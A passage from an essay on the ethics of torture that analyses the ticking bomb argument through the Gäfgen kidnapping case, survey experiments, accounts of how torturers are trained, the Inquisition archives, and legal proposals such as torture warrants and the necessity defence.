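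A German court convicted Daschner and the officer in 2004 but gave them only small suspended fines. Gäfgen, who was serving a life sentence for murder, complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In June 2010 its Grand Chamber held that Germany had violated the ban on torture and inhuman treatment. It classed the threat as inhuman treatment because it was not cruel enough to count as torture. The judges accepted that the officers had been trying to save a child, but said the ban applied regardless of what the person mistreated had done or what the officials' motives were. They also found the fines far too light to deter anyone. They let Gäfgen's murder conviction stand because he had confessed again at his trial after the judge told him his earlier statements could not be used against him.

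The table compares both cases with the six factual premises, treating the danger to the boy as the "bomb" in Frankfurt.

| Premise | Murad, Manila, 1995 | Gäfgen, Frankfurt, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| There is an imminent deadly threat | There was a plot, but the police did not know about it when they began | No, the boy was already dead |
| The captive is responsible | Yes | Yes |
| He knows what the police need to know | Yes | Yes |
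| He tells the truth under torture | Yes, eventually | Yes, under the threat of it |
| He tells it in time | Not if the bomb had been hours from exploding | No, it was too late before the police arrested him |
| Nothing else would work | Doubtful, because of the laptop | No, the German court found that the police had milder measures left |

Murad's case is a weak example of a ticking bomb, but it does show that torture can reveal a real plot that the interrogators had not suspected. Some people give this as a reason for torturing prisoners routinely. Anyone persuaded by it has given up the idea that torture should be rare, because the police would have to torture people before they knew of any bomb, and most of those people would have nothing comparable to reveal.

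The Frankfurt case is much closer to the imagined one. The police had the right man and had good reason to think so, and he told them the truth within minutes. No practice of torture in German police stations grew out of it. The case was a kidnapping, so it doesn't refute Mayerfeld's claim that no counter-terrorist campaign has produced a verified ticking bomb. But Gross can fairly say that an official may face a choice very like the imagined one.

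The example also shows that more than one premise can fail in a case that appears to meet them all. Daschner reasonably believed the boy was alive, but the boy was already dead, and nothing Gäfgen said under threat could have saved him. On McMahan's account, Daschner's belief matters for judging him, while the truth matters for judging the act. The sixth premise failed because Daschner's colleagues still had other measures to try, and he decided not to wait for them.

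### Testing principles with imaginary cases

None of this has to be a problem for a philosopher who uses the ticking bomb only to test a principle. As Allhoff says, he draws no conclusions from it about cases that lack its stipulated facts. McMahan goes further and defends the use of imaginary cases as a method.

His opponent was Albie Sachs, a South African judge whom the security police had tortured under apartheid. In his opening address at a conference on torture, Sachs told the philosophers that he could not attend their sessions because it would be "horrific" to discuss the subject by inventing situations. He preferred to describe his own torture. After he collapsed on the floor, his captors poured water on him, lifted him up and forced his eyes open with their fingers.

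McMahan agrees that the description is powerful but thinks Sachs is wrong about why. He asks us to keep every physical detail and change who the people are. The man on the floor is now a torturer and jailer for the apartheid government, and his captors are beating him and keeping him awake to learn where he put the keys to cells that hold African National Congress members, who are being tortured. McMahan's own reaction changes a great deal. He thinks someone who believes that beating the jailer is wrong would now have to argue for that view, though he does not claim that the beating would be right. So part of our reaction to Sachs's story comes from Sachs's innocence and his captors' cause, and we needed an imagined case to find that out.

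McMahan thinks imaginary cases should generally work this way. To test whether intention matters morally, a philosopher can invent two cases with the same movements and results, except that one agent intends the harm and the other only foresees it. If people from many cultures judge the two agents differently, that is some evidence that intention matters. Two historical events would differ in many other ways. In O'Neill's terms, the philosopher is abstracting, which is harmless if what he leaves out is irrelevant to the question.

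McMahan's criticism of the ticking bomb case differs from Shue's. He thinks the stakes are too high. When thousands of lives depend on the captive's answer, readers assume that the number of lives justifies the torture, and they miss what he considers the better explanation, the captive's responsibility for the threat. His own example therefore has only one innocent victim. In the Frankfurt case, too, one child's life was at stake, and many Germans sympathized with Daschner.

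McMahan also thinks that refusing to discuss such cases is irresponsible, because a soldier might one day face what seems a compelling moral case for torture and would need to know how to tell whether it is one. Shue's critics can use this point to argue that the soldier needs criteria, while his defenders can reply that criteria would help only if the soldier could tell whether the situation met them. Daschner, for example, could not have known that the boy was dead.

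In *How to Use Imaginary Cases in Normative Theory*, the political scientist Keith Dowding offers a way to sort out these objections, using a distinction from experimental social science. An experiment has internal validity if the factor the researcher varied produced the result, and external validity if the result holds outside the laboratory. Dowding argues that imaginary cases can fail on either count, but that this is no reason to give up the method. A critic should specify how someone is using a case and why that use fails.

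McMahan's worry about high stakes concerns internal validity, since he suspects that the captive's guilt produces an intuition we attribute to the number of lives at stake. The idealizations Shue identifies concern external validity. They don't undermine the judgement about the imagined bomber, but they prevent us from applying it to a real prisoner. On this reading, McMahan and Shue have little to disagree about, since McMahan uses the example to test a principle and Shue objects to using it to make policy.

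### How one exception becomes a wedge

Scheppele is more wary of conceding the imaginary case. She describes it as a wedge, because anyone who admits they would torture the nuclear terrorist is soon arguing about how to weigh "lives saved" against "techniques used".

An argument about how many lives would justify torture concerns only one feature of the original example. The certainty that the captive was guilty, knew where the bomb was and would tell the truth helped to persuade people just as much as the size of the bomb did. A defender of torture can lower the number of lives from a million to a thousand, or drop the certainty altogether, as Schumer did, and still seem to be discussing the principle that the listener has already accepted.

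Scheppele argues that the real interrogations of the early 2000s lacked every persuasive element of the example except "the hypothetical balancing of lives". Her argument, which she calls sociological, compares the imagined choice with the choices interrogators really faced. She concludes that the further a real situation is from the hypothetical, the more reluctant we should be to allow torture. Someone who grants that they would torture the man in Manhattan can therefore stop at that concession and ask, of any actual prisoner, which of the other facts are true.

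McMahan recommends much the same reply for tactical reasons. He says the ticking bomb case is very good at convincing people that torture is not absolutely wrong, and that opponents who deny this will seem naive or obtuse. He thinks they would do better to grant the point and explain why it has so little to do with law. Scheppele worries about people who grant the point but never hear the explanation.

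One poll suggests that the wedge had less effect on the American public than she might have feared. In January 2005 USA Today, CNN and Gallup asked 1,008 adults whether they would approve of torturing known terrorists who knew details of future attacks on the United States, if the government thought it necessary. Scheppele reports that 59 per cent would not, even though the question assumed that the prisoners were terrorists and had the information. Perhaps this was because it asked about their government and not about what they would do alone in a room with a bomber. Opinion also depended on the method. 82 per cent thought it wrong to strap prisoners to boards and force their heads underwater until they thought they were drowning, but only 48 per cent objected to depriving prisoners of sleep for several days.

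### Which facts change people's minds

A single poll question cannot show which part of the story people are responding to. *Measuring Support for Torture*, a conference paper, argues that standard polls leave out several morally relevant facts that would probably affect the answers. Experiments can vary those facts one at a time.

Joseph Spino and Denise Cummins showed several hundred people online different versions of the ticking bomb case. Jarrett (2014) reports in *People's support for torture in "ticking time bomb scenarios"* that fewer people endorsed torture when they read that it would probably fail or that the interrogators had other methods available. More people endorsed it when they read that the suspect was a terrorist or had planted the bomb, although they did not think this made him more likely to know where the bomb was. Spino and Cummins concluded that people endorsed torture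 partly as a punishment, and that the case gives little support to legal torture because its appeal depends on such unrealistic assumptions.

McMahan could accept the results and reject the first of those conclusions. On his theory, a man who planted the bomb has made himself liable to harm, and an innocent witness has not, even if both know where it is. People who distinguish between the two may have a sound sense of justice and no wish for revenge. His theory has more trouble explaining why it should matter that the suspect is a terrorist apart from this bomb, since liability depends on responsibility for the particular threat, so that part of the effect does look like retribution.

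Earlier research that Hassner reviews found similar results. Kevin Carlsmith and Avani Sood found in 2009 that people were more willing to torture a suspect they believed was directly involved in terrorism, regardless of what they read about whether torture would work. A 2004 poll by the Program on International Policy Attitudes found more support for torture when there was a strong chance that the detainee had crucial information than when the chance was modest. It also found more support for torture to stop a possible attack than for torture to learn about a suspected member of a terrorist group.

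For his own experiments in April 2021, Hassner used these findings to design a scenario in which support would be high. The CIA holds a suspect who has information about a future attack but refuses to talk, and depriving him of sleep would make him more likely to cooperate. Of the 254 people who read this version, 76 per cent approved, compared with 30 to 50 per cent in most earlier surveys of support for torture. The gap fits Shue's complaint, since Hassner had stated as facts what real interrogators can only guess. But sleep deprivation is also the form of torture that Americans object to least, so the idealizations cannot explain the whole gap.

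Hassner divided the rest of his first sample, which had 1,031 people in all, into groups that read an extra sentence or two.

| What the group read in addition | Share approving |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 76% |
| He probably won't reveal anything new but could help to confirm suspicions | 74% |
| The interrogation might last a month | 60% |
| Both of these | 64% |

Telling people that the information would be modest made almost no difference. This is compatible with Spino and Cummins's finding that people cared whether torture would work, because Hassner told his readers that the torture would still be of some use. The month made a difference of 16 percentage points.

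In a second survey, of 1,116 people, Hassner gave everyone the basic scenario and then told those who approved that the interrogation might take a month. Overall support fell from 76 to 46 per cent. Of those who explained why they had changed their minds, 61 per cent said that a month was too long to keep someone awake. About a third chose a practical reason, either that the method was too slow to prevent an imminent attack or that the information would be out of date.

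Urgency mattered very little to the people Hassner surveyed. He asked those who had opposed torture from the start what might change their minds. Only 8 per cent chose learning that the attack would happen very soon, while 29 per cent chose learning that the suspect had precise information about it, and 40 per cent said that none of the options would change their minds. He also asked those who still approved after hearing about the month what would turn them against the interrogation. Almost half chose learning that the suspect was not a terrorist, and just 6 per cent chose learning that the attack was a long way off.

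Hassner warns that these last questions came at the end of a survey full of loaded ones. He recruited his respondents through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and they knew that the scenario was fictional. Even so, the results give some support to McMahan's suspicion about the example. People seem to care more about who the captive is than about the deadline, although the deadline is what makes torture appear necessary.

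Television may be one reason so many people expect torture to be quick. Bourke (2018), in *State Torture*, treats Jack Bauer of *24* as an embodiment of the contemporary argument about torture, including the ticking bomb argument. She quotes Gary Solis, who taught the law of war to cadets at West Point and tried to persuade them that Bauer's methods "would open the wrong doors". He said that persuading them was like trying to stomp out an anthill.

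Solis's complaint is an anecdote about one group of cadets, but there is experimental evidence too. Erin Kearns and Joseph Young had volunteers watch clips from *24* in which torture worked, failed or did not occur, and found that people who had watched it work expressed more support for it afterwards. *Persuasive and Unpersuasive Critiques of Torture* cites research by Casey Delehanty and Kearns which found that heroes of popular films also tend to use torture successfully against a threat. The experiment measured opinions shortly after people watched a few clips, so it cannot show how long the effect lasts or how eight seasons of the programme affected viewers.

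## Why a single act needs a standing institution

Nobody who tells the story of the ticking bomb explains where the torturer came from. He is simply there when the police bring in the captive, and he knows what to do. This is the abstraction that Shue objects to. Skilled torturers work for organizations, which recruit them, train them and give them orders. With the details that other writers have added, Shue's point becomes an argument in five steps:

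1. A torturer who has only a few hours, and must not kill the captive, needs skill.
2. He can acquire that skill only through training.
3. Training him takes instructors, equipment, doctors, research and people to practise on.
4. All of these must exist before the emergency begins.
5. A government that plans for even one act of torture must therefore maintain a practice of torture.

A practice here means staff, premises and rules that remain between emergencies. If the argument is sound, anyone who agrees to official preparations for a single evening's torture has also agreed to such a practice.

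### What training does to the torturer

The steps about training come mainly from the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale's paper "Training Torturers" (2006), which she summarized in the newsletter *Preventing Torture within the fight against terrorism* (2007). She begins with the kind of torturer a ticking bomb case would require. He must be an expert, because he has to get the information as fast as possible without killing the man who has it. He must also be discreet, obey at once and feel no sympathy for the person he tortures.

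Wolfendale writes that most torturers are soldiers or military policemen from elite units, as they were in Greece, South Africa and South America. These units often put their own recruits through something close to torture. The British SAS blindfolds trainees, puts them in stress positions, bombards them with noise and interrogates them for 48 hours. The Greek Army Police Corps brutalized its trainees and refused them food. This training teaches recruits interrogation skills and makes them less sensitive to their own and other people's suffering.

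Torturers also learn to think of themselves as professionals. One whom Wolfendale quotes called himself "a conscientious professional" who knew what to do and when to do it. Such a man takes pride in carrying out an order well and leaves his superiors to decide whether it was right. The ticking bomb scenario requires this attitude, since a torturer who stopped to ask whether the captive was guilty would waste time, but a man who has it will probably also obey when there is no bomb.

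Defenders of torture can reply that a torturer's superiors would give the order only in a real emergency. Wolfendale answers that abuse is a foreseeable result of training people to obey orders to torture, and that in many years of research she had found no government that tortured only in ticking bomb cases. This finding is striking, but the regimes she describes in Greece and South Africa used torture for repression and were hardly trying to confine it to emergencies.

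Governments also train people for terrible acts that they hope never to order. The crew of a nuclear submarine can rehearse a launch on a simulator for years without killing anyone, but a torturer has to learn how a terrified person behaves when he cannot make the pain stop, and a volunteer can always make it stop. Resistance training, which prepares soldiers for capture, is the closest equivalent to a simulator, but even there the trainee knows that his own side will release him. Unless torturers can learn enough from such exercises, the government has to make people suffer to train them, even in years when there is no bomb.

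### Doctors, researchers and judges

The captive has to stay alive and conscious enough to answer, so a torturer needs medical help. Even Daschner's hurried plan in Frankfurt called for medical supervision. A torture programme therefore has to find doctors who will set aside their professional ethics, and has to protect them afterwards.

In *A utilitarian argument against torture interrogation of terrorists* (2004), the social psychologist Jean Maria Arrigo examined how an official American torture programme would work in practice and what else it would involve. She drew on criminology, organizational theory, the historical record and her own interviews with military professionals. She set aside arguments about rights and virtue because they do not directly address the concerns of the scientists and officials responsible for national security. According to O'Rourke and colleagues, a 2003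 version of her argument held that official torture programmes repeatedly damage health care, biomedical research, the police, the courts, the military and the government.

Research into torture methods is one way the damage might spread. A government that wants torture to work quickly will want to know which methods work, and since nobody can find out ethically, the researchers have to work in secret. Arrigo warned that this creates an opportunity for illegal experiments on human beings for other purposes. Her examples were MKULTRA, the CIA's Cold War project on mind control, and the US Department of Energy's radiation studies. Official ethics inquiries found criminal research on human subjects in both. Neither project began as preparation for a ticking bomb, so they are better evidence about secret research in general than about what a torture programme would lead to.

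Secrecy is also a problem for judges. A prisoner who has survived torture may complain to a court or challenge the evidence against him, and the judge must then either expose the programme or help conceal it.

People who justify torture by its consequences seldom count these harms. Catherine McDonald, a philosopher writing in the same newsletter as Wolfendale, objects that they weigh only the captive's suffering against the lives at stake. She would add the corruption of law and medicine, the ruin of the torturers, the training they need and any further bombings that torture provokes. McDonald concludes that torture could never produce a net benefit in the ticking bomb case. That seems too strong if the bomb is nuclear, but the institution does harm every year, whether or not there is a bomb.

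To illustrate the scale with invented numbers, suppose a country wants ten torturers available at all times, each serves for five years, and an apparent ticking bomb turns up once in twenty years. The country has to train forty torturers for one interrogation. If each practises on three prisoners, 120 people suffer in preparation for it. If all six factual premises hold in only 26 per cent of these apparent emergencies, as in the earlier calculation that gave each premise a probability of 0.8, about 460 people suffer in training for each bomb that torture finds. Someone who weighs only lives against suffering might accept that to save Paris, but the answer is much less obvious for the apartment buildings in Walzer's example.

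### Luban's torture culture and Shue's change of mind

In *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, Luban (2005) suggests why people who hate cruelty might overlook the institution. Rulers have tortured to enjoy a victory, to terrorize their subjects, to punish and to extract confessions. Liberals, by which Luban means people who believe in limited government and individual rights, have to reject all four purposes. The remaining purpose, gathering intelligence to prevent an attack, lets them imagine "kindly torturers rather than tyrants", decent people who hate what they have to do.

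Luban considers this a dangerous delusion. He argues that people who tell ticking bomb stories present torture as an emergency exception, then use our intuitions about the exception to justify permanent practices and procedures. They start by denying that torture belongs in a liberal culture and end up constructing what he calls a torture culture. His charge is fair against anyone who uses the ticking bomb case to justify a training programme, but not against Allhoff, who uses it only to refute absolutism.

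An institution that gathers intelligence can also serve the other purposes on Luban's list. *The Torture Debate and the Toleration of Torture* (Wolfendale, 2019) takes an example from Albie Sachs, the South African judge who refused to discuss invented cases. By the time the security police deprived him of sleep, any information he had was two years old. Sachs concluded that they wanted to break him and show that they were stronger.

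Shue's 1978 essay left room for a rare, conscientious torturer who would act only in a case like the bomb in Paris. He withdrew that concession in *Torture in Dreamland*. He argued that we can imagine torture that is both rare and competent, but no government can build an institution that tortures only rarely, because torturers need an organization to keep them competent. Wolfendale's account of training suggests that conscience is as hard to institutionalize as rarity, because a conscientious torturer would ask whether his orders were justified, and torturers are trained not to ask.

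Shue's view of the law hardly changed, since he had already wanted a strict ban in 1978. But he no longer believed that a government could plan to employ anyone who fit the exception.

### What the Inquisition's records show

The argument assumes that an organization makes torture work better, and historians can check this against the records of organizations that tortured. *The Cost of Torture* (Hassner, 2020) uses the archives of the Spanish Inquisition because evidence on modern torture is sparse. A blog essay, *The Spanish Inquisition and the Effectiveness of Torture* (2020), describes his two sets of records, one from the Toledo cases and the other from the investigation of a network of secret Jews in Mexico between 1596 and 1601. Hassner read many hundreds of handwritten manuscripts for the book that followed, *Anatomy of Torture* (2022). The book's chapter on Ciudad Real, "Learning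 to Torture", covers the years from 1484 to 1515.

The Toledo inquisitors tortured only 123 of their suspects, about 12 per cent, and they did not hurry. They could hold a suspect for months without telling him the charge while they collected evidence from other people. When he was brought before the judges, they told him only to tell the truth, and sent him back to his cell if he had nothing to say. The inquisitors usually asked no questions during torture either, so the suspect could not simply tell them what they wanted to hear.

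The torture itself could work quickly once it began. On 16 May 1596 in Mexico City, Pedro Rodríguez Saz started to talk after the second turn of the cord. He named the people with whom he had kept a Jewish fast and the house where they had met. He also listed the fish, chickpeas, eggs and fruit he ate afterwards. The inquisitors had other witnesses against him and could compare his account with theirs.

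Hassner found that people tortured by the Inquisition gave information about collaborators, places and events that matched the accounts of witnesses who were not tortured. The inquisitors still distrusted testimony given under torture. They used it to test what they already suspected and did not expect it to produce new leads.

Other historians read the archives differently. Soyer (2017) finds far more evidence in the Spanish and Portuguese records that torture was counterproductive. The confessions the Toledo inquisitors got by torture are also weaker evidence than they seem. They all matched the court's information closely enough to support a conviction, but the court tortured people only after building a case against them. The agreement between witnesses in different situations is better evidence, although the same inquisitors questioned them all.

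The Inquisition had strict rules on torture, according to History News Network. The inquisitors who ordered torture had to attend it, and the victim had to repeat his confession in full two or three days later. They could torture a suspect only once, but they got around this by "suspending" a session and resuming it as often as they liked. Since even such a methodical bureaucracy evaded its own rule, a modern government has little reason to expect its torturers to respect the limits it sets.

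If Hassner is right, whether torture produces reliable information depends more on the organization's files, other witnesses and patience than on the torturer's skill. This supports the claim that effective torture needs an institution, but it also means that the institution would be of little use against a bomb due to explode tonight, when the police have no time to build a file or wait for a second confession. In *Intelligence and Interrogation*, a summary of his own work, Hassner goes further, claiming that torture has never located a ticking bomb and never will. The archives cannot establish that, because the inquisitors were investigating networks of believers, while police looking for a bomb need one address, which they may be able to check within the hour.

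### Amateurs, soldiers and one-off acts

Some defenders would deny that fast torture needs skill, since anyone can hurt a man who is tied to a chair. Seumas Miller's *Torture*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentions that police in India frequently torture thieves to find out where they hid stolen goods. In the Frankfurt case, a threat was enough. But Miller also quotes an account of Australian police beating a criminal named James Finch, who would not talk whatever they did to him.

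Crude methods therefore work sometimes, but nobody knows how often. The obstacles that Bloche describes in *Toward a Science of Torture?* would also prevent a comparison of trained and untrained torturers. The claim that fast torture needs skill is plausible but unproven. A government that relies on amateurs probably accepts a greater risk that the captive will faint, die or lie until the deadline passes. The Indian example also shows that crude torture does not necessarily stay rare.

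A government that used its existing staff to torture might not need a new institution, but the practice would still exist inside the army or the intelligence service, so most of the argument would hold. Wolfendale found that torturers usually come from elite military units. Some of the skills are already there, since interrogators know how to question people and special forces instructors know the effects of stress positions and lost sleep. After 2001 the CIA turned to psychologists with a background in resistance training. But the instructors would still have to learn a different job, because they are used to preparing colleagues to resist interrogation, not to breaking an enemy who has not consented.

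Miller avoids the argument because, like McMahan, he would excuse a rare act of torture but never legalize it. In an earlier version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he complains that the debate tends to conflate a one-off act of torture with its legalization by a state facing a continuing terrorist threat. *Ethics of Detention and Interrogation* similarly argues that someone may have to choose torture to avoid a greater harm without the choice becoming policy, so long as they bear a personal moral burden.

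In a 2006 article, the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff defends a single act of torture but opposes Dershowitz's torture warrants. His example is Dirty Harry, the film detective who steps on a kidnapper's wounded leg to make him reveal where he has hidden a girl. Steinhoff returned to the subject in "Justifying Defensive Torture", a chapter in a collection edited by Clucas, Johnstone and Ward.

Harry has no instructors, doctors or research budget. Miller and Steinhoff can accept the whole argument about institutions, because its conclusion applies only to governments that plan to torture and does not show that an unplanned act is impossible or wrong. But a defender of torture who relies on someone like Harry cannot also claim an expert's chance of success. He probably has to accept worse odds, although someone who cares only about the number of lives saved might accept them when a city is in danger.

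Wolfendale doubts that real torturers are as isolated as Harry. She thinks that picturing torture as a single act against a guilty man, done purely to save lives, hides how deeply torture is embedded in American institutions, including the police and the military. The philosopher Marcia Baron asks why people expect us to say whether we would torture to prevent a catastrophe, but never whether we would commit or order a rape to prevent one. Torturers often use rape, so anyone who defends torture in principle has to explain why rape would be excluded. Wolfendale answers that people already regard torture, unlike rape, as violence that a state might legitimately use.

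McMahan could reply that this explains why philosophers discuss torture but doesn't show whether torture would wrong a guilty terrorist. Daschner is also a fairly good example of an official acting outside any established practice, since he had to overrule his own heads of department. The German police could not have trained someone for his role without creating the institution that Shue and Wolfendale warn about. But a legislature can decide in advance how the law will treat an official who does what he did.

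## Warrants, necessity defences and other legal forms of exception

A legislature preparing for another case like Daschner's must decide who may authorize torture, whether the decision comes before or after the act, and what happens to an official who turns out to be wrong. After 2001, lawyers and philosophers proposed five main designs. A judge could issue a torture warrant in advance. The law could regulate torture as it regulates police shootings. The law could keep the ban but let a torturer plead necessity at his trial. An official could break the ban openly and then ask the public to forgive him. Or the courts could punish every torturer and consider his reasons only in sentencing.

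| Design | Who decides | When | Public or secret | An official who was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture warrant | A judge, or perhaps the president | Before the act | Open in principle, but security courts usually seal their files | Faces no charge if he was honest with the judge |
| Regulation | The interrogators, under rules written in advance | Before, with review afterwards | Public rules, probably secret interrogations | Keeps his immunity if he acted in good faith |
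| Necessity defence | The interrogator, then a court | After | Usually a public trial | Goes free if his belief was reasonable |
| Official disobedience | The official, then the public | After | Public, because he must disclose what he did | Faces conviction unless the public forgives him |
| Full punishment | The legislature, which has forbidden torture; a court chooses only the sentence | After | A public trial | Goes to prison, perhaps for a shorter time |

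Suppose an informer tells the police that a bomb will explode in a railway station that evening and that a certain van driver delivered it. The police arrest the driver, and an interrogator tortures him for two hours. The driver knows nothing, because the informer has confused him with a colleague.

### A judge's permission in advance

In *Tortured Reasoning*, Dershowitz (2004) traces the idea of a torture warrant to a visit to Israel in the late 1980s. When he condemned the security service's rough interrogations in lectures there, people of all political views responded with the ticking bomb argument. He realized that they were using a very rare case to justify a pervasive practice. So he asked his audiences why they did not limit the practice to that case, and why an interrogator should not have to persuade a judge first. The judges recoiled from approving anything so barbaric.

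Under Dershowitz's torture warrant proposal, a judge would hear the evidence against a particular captive and decide whether to allow a nonlethal method. His notorious example was a sterilized needle under the fingernails. In *The Torture Warrant* (2004), Dershowitz prefers a judge because judges are supposed to weigh liberty against security, but he accepts that an executive warrant would also make someone accountable. According to The Forward's *Experts Debate ‘Ticking-bomb’ Torture*, he wanted the president or the chief justice to sign the warrant.

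A judge would probably grant a warrant to torture the van driver, because the judge would have very little time, a statement from a trusted informer, and nobody to speak for the driver. The warrant would then protect the interrogator legally unless he had lied to get it. Dershowitz considers this an advantage, since he thinks an interrogator should not have to risk prison by guessing how a court will later see a close case. The Harvard Crimson's *Torture, Civil Libertarian Style* quotes his view that the judge who issued the warrant "would be accountable". But American judges are immune from lawsuits over honest mistakes on the bench, so this judge would face little more than criticism, and only if the public learned who had signed. The driver might have no claim against anyone, because his torture was lawful.

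The result also depends on how much proof the judge demands. Marcy Strauss, the law professor Dershowitz was answering, asked how certain the evidence would have to be and how many lives would have to be at stake. Dershowitz agrees that no rule can settle such questions, but says somebody has to answer them under any system, and judges would do it better than junior officials acting in secret. Kleinig (2005), in *Ticking Bombs and Torture Warrants*, notes that Jeremy Bentham, who defended torture in manuscripts of the 1770s, wanted as much certainty as a criminal conviction requires. That standard would probably have protected the driver, but hardly any application made in an hour could meet it.

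### Whether a warrant would make torture rarer

Dershowitz says he opposes torture and wants less of it. His main premise is that any government facing an imminent mass killing would torture a captive who could prevent it, whatever the law said. When he asks audiences whether they expect this, almost nobody disagrees. He also believed in 2004 that the United States was already using at least moderate forms of torture. If torture will happen anyway, he argues, it is better to have a judge, a written record and limits than to leave it to officials whose superiors can deny everything. He thinks warrants would make torture less frequent, less severe and shorter.

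William Schulz, the director of Amnesty International USA, asked whether Dershowitz would also favour warrants for police brutality and prisoner rape. Dershowitz replied with "a heuristic 'yes'", if a warrant would bring these abuses under judicial control. The answer is consistent, but it shows how much his argument depends on that control.

Dershowitz's premise covers both the torture that a government might use if it ever held Shue's bomber and what American interrogators were reportedly doing in 2003, such as hooding prisoners and chaining them in painful positions. Few of those prisoners' cases could have met the test for a warrant, so the requirement would have helped them only if the government had punished interrogators who tortured without one. Dershowitz accepts that the requirement must be "properly enforced", but a government that can enforce it can also enforce a ban. His argument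 therefore also depends on officials obeying a rule with an emergency exception more readily than one without. They might, but he offers no direct evidence that they would.

Dershowitz's two examples come from surveillance. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration allegedly tapped Martin Luther King's telephone on national security grounds. The attorney general could then authorize such taps alone, and Dershowitz thinks no judge today would approve one on such flimsy grounds. In August 2001 the government did not ask for a national security warrant against Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student later convicted over the September 11 plot, because its lawyers expected a refusal. Both examples suggest that a warrant requirement restrains officials who could otherwise act lawfully on their own authority. But torture is already a crime, so a torture warrant would permit something the law now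 prohibits, and neither example shows what effect that would have.

Kleinig doubts that judges would refuse many applications. He cites the secret American court that hears surveillance requests under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It heard only the government's side, and from 2002 to 2004 it approved 4,706 of 4,713 applications, at least in part. The court looks less compliant in the fuller figures that the federal judiciary began to publish after a reform in 2015. In 2017 it rejected 26 of 1,614 applications outright, refused 50 in part and modified 391, which together make up about 29 per cent. The two sets of figures do not count quite the same things, but outright refusal was rare in both. Modification helps a torture victim less than it helps someone under surveillance, because the van driver would still have been tortured if the judge had cut his two hours to one.

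Dershowitz replies that approval rates leave out the weak applications that agents never submit. Kleinig suspects that agents who fear a refusal act without asking, and nobody outside can check because the files are sealed. The New York Times reported something similar in December 2005, when it revealed that the National Security Agency had been intercepting Americans' international communications without going to the court. A judge would also find it harder to refuse a torture warrant than a wiretap warrant. If he refuses and the bomb explodes, everyone will know he could have prevented it, but if he approves the torture of an innocent man, the file may stay sealed.

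The rate at which judges refuse torture warrants does not by itself show whether requiring warrants reduces torture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that interrogators secretly torture 100 captives a year. A warrant requirement makes them drop 20 of the weaker cases, but it also brings in 30 new cases from officers who would never have broken the law and are willing to ask a judge. If judges approve nearly every request, the total rises to about 110. Torture becomes rarer only if the cases that interrogators drop outnumber the new ones that judges approve, and a court's approval rate does not measure either number.

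Strauss thought that warrants would invite more torture. Dershowitz says he would reconsider his proposal if that were true, but he cannot see how it could be, because a warrant only adds a stage of review. He overlooks cases in which officials would torture only because they could get a warrant. The judge Richard Posner had such cases in mind when he wrote that some officials would explore the outer limits of any permission, and that "having been regularized, the practice will become regular". Both sides cite Israel. Kleinig says that torture there, if anything, increased while the government sanctioned it, whereas Dershowitz says that this openness made it possible for the Supreme Court to outlaw the methods in 1999.

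### Treating torture like a police shooting

Eric Posner, Richard's son, and Adrian Vermeule, both law professors, think the law should not treat torture as a special case. In *Should coercive interrogation be legal?*, Posner and Vermeule (2006) use "coercive interrogation" to mean force used to extract information that will save others, and they concentrate on force severe enough to count as torture. Most academics wanted to keep it illegal but let officials off in extreme cases, an approach Posner and Vermeule call "outlaw and forgive" in their abstract. They find this puzzling, because no country bans its police from killing anyone and then expects an officer who shoots a gunman to hope for a pardon.

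One proposal is to set out in law, in advance, when officials may use coercion and which methods they may use. The law might also require a warrant. It would punish officials who had no good justification, but give immunity to those who acted in good faith. The van driver's interrogator would escape punishment if he had followed the rules and honestly trusted the informer. Unless the law also required a warrant, nobody outside his own service would have had to approve the coercion beforehand.

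American law already contains a similar defence in the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005, which Posner quotes on his website. Officials charged over interrogation practices that the government had authorized and declared lawful have a defence if they did not know the practices were unlawful and a person of ordinary sense would not have known either. Relying in good faith on a lawyer's advice counts in their favour.

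Anyone who thinks torture is sometimes justified but should always be illegal has to explain how it differs from shooting. A police officer normally shoots someone who is visibly threatening people, often in front of witnesses, and if he kills someone by mistake, somebody has to explain the death. An interrogator acts in a locked room on a guess about what another person knows, so he is more likely to be wrong and less likely to be found out. Posner and Vermeule consider the usual institutional arguments for a ban empirically implausible, and they also doubt that emergency powers work like a ratchet. But when they compare torture with shooting, they assume that courts could review both equally well, and a person who was tortured might find it hard to prove what happened.

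In *Absolute Prohibitions of Torture* (2007), a post on the blog Opinio Juris, the law professor Roger Alford objected that torture is not open to trade-offs of this kind. He cited the countries that had joined the Convention and a poll in which 32 per cent of Americans said that torturing suspected terrorists was never justified. Posner and Vermeule replied on the blog the same day, in *Coercive Interrogation* (2007), that he was confusing a legal ban with a moral one. They have a point, since a person can want torture to be illegal without thinking it always wrong. The poll also gives Alford little support, because about two thirds of respondents did not choose "never".

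### Pleading necessity at a trial

Under a necessity defence, torture remains illegal. The interrogator decides alone whether to use it, and if prosecutors charge him, he argues that it was the only way to prevent a greater harm. In *Torture Warrants, Self-Defense, and Necessity*, Allhoff compares this defence with warrants, self-defence and civil disobedience and prefers it to all three. He thinks warrants could make abuse easier, while a necessity defence allows for an extreme emergency but still holds the torturer to account.

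The van driver's interrogator would have a fair chance of acquittal. Under the Israeli necessity defence, as an official commission interpreted it in 1987, the court judges the defendant by what he reasonably believed, even if he was wrong. The interrogator would have to show that the informer had been reliable before and that there had been no time to try anything else. If he had acted on a rumour, the defence should fail.

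Dershowitz expects jurors to be swayed by the outcome. He thinks no jury would convict a torturer who found the bomb, even if he had acted on a hunch or out of bigotry, but some would convict one who was wrong despite excellent evidence. He makes this point against Elaine Scarry, who opposes warrants and would rather leave the judgement to a jury. An American kidnapping case suggests that he is right about cases where torture succeeds. Police choked a suspect and twisted his arm until he revealed where his partner was holding the victim. According to Dershowitz, the federal appeals court approved of this as the reasonable conduct of "concerned officers".

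Dershowitz's other objection is that the necessity defence is for emergencies the law did not foresee. It excuses someone who lies to the police because gunmen are holding his family, but it cannot give standing authority to a security service that interrogates people every week. Kleinig agrees that a defendant can plead necessity in a particular case but that it can never be the basis of a policy. Dershowitz also asks what would happen if a suspect hit his interrogator and then pleaded necessity himself. An innocent suspect in agony, such as the van driver, would have a very strong claim.

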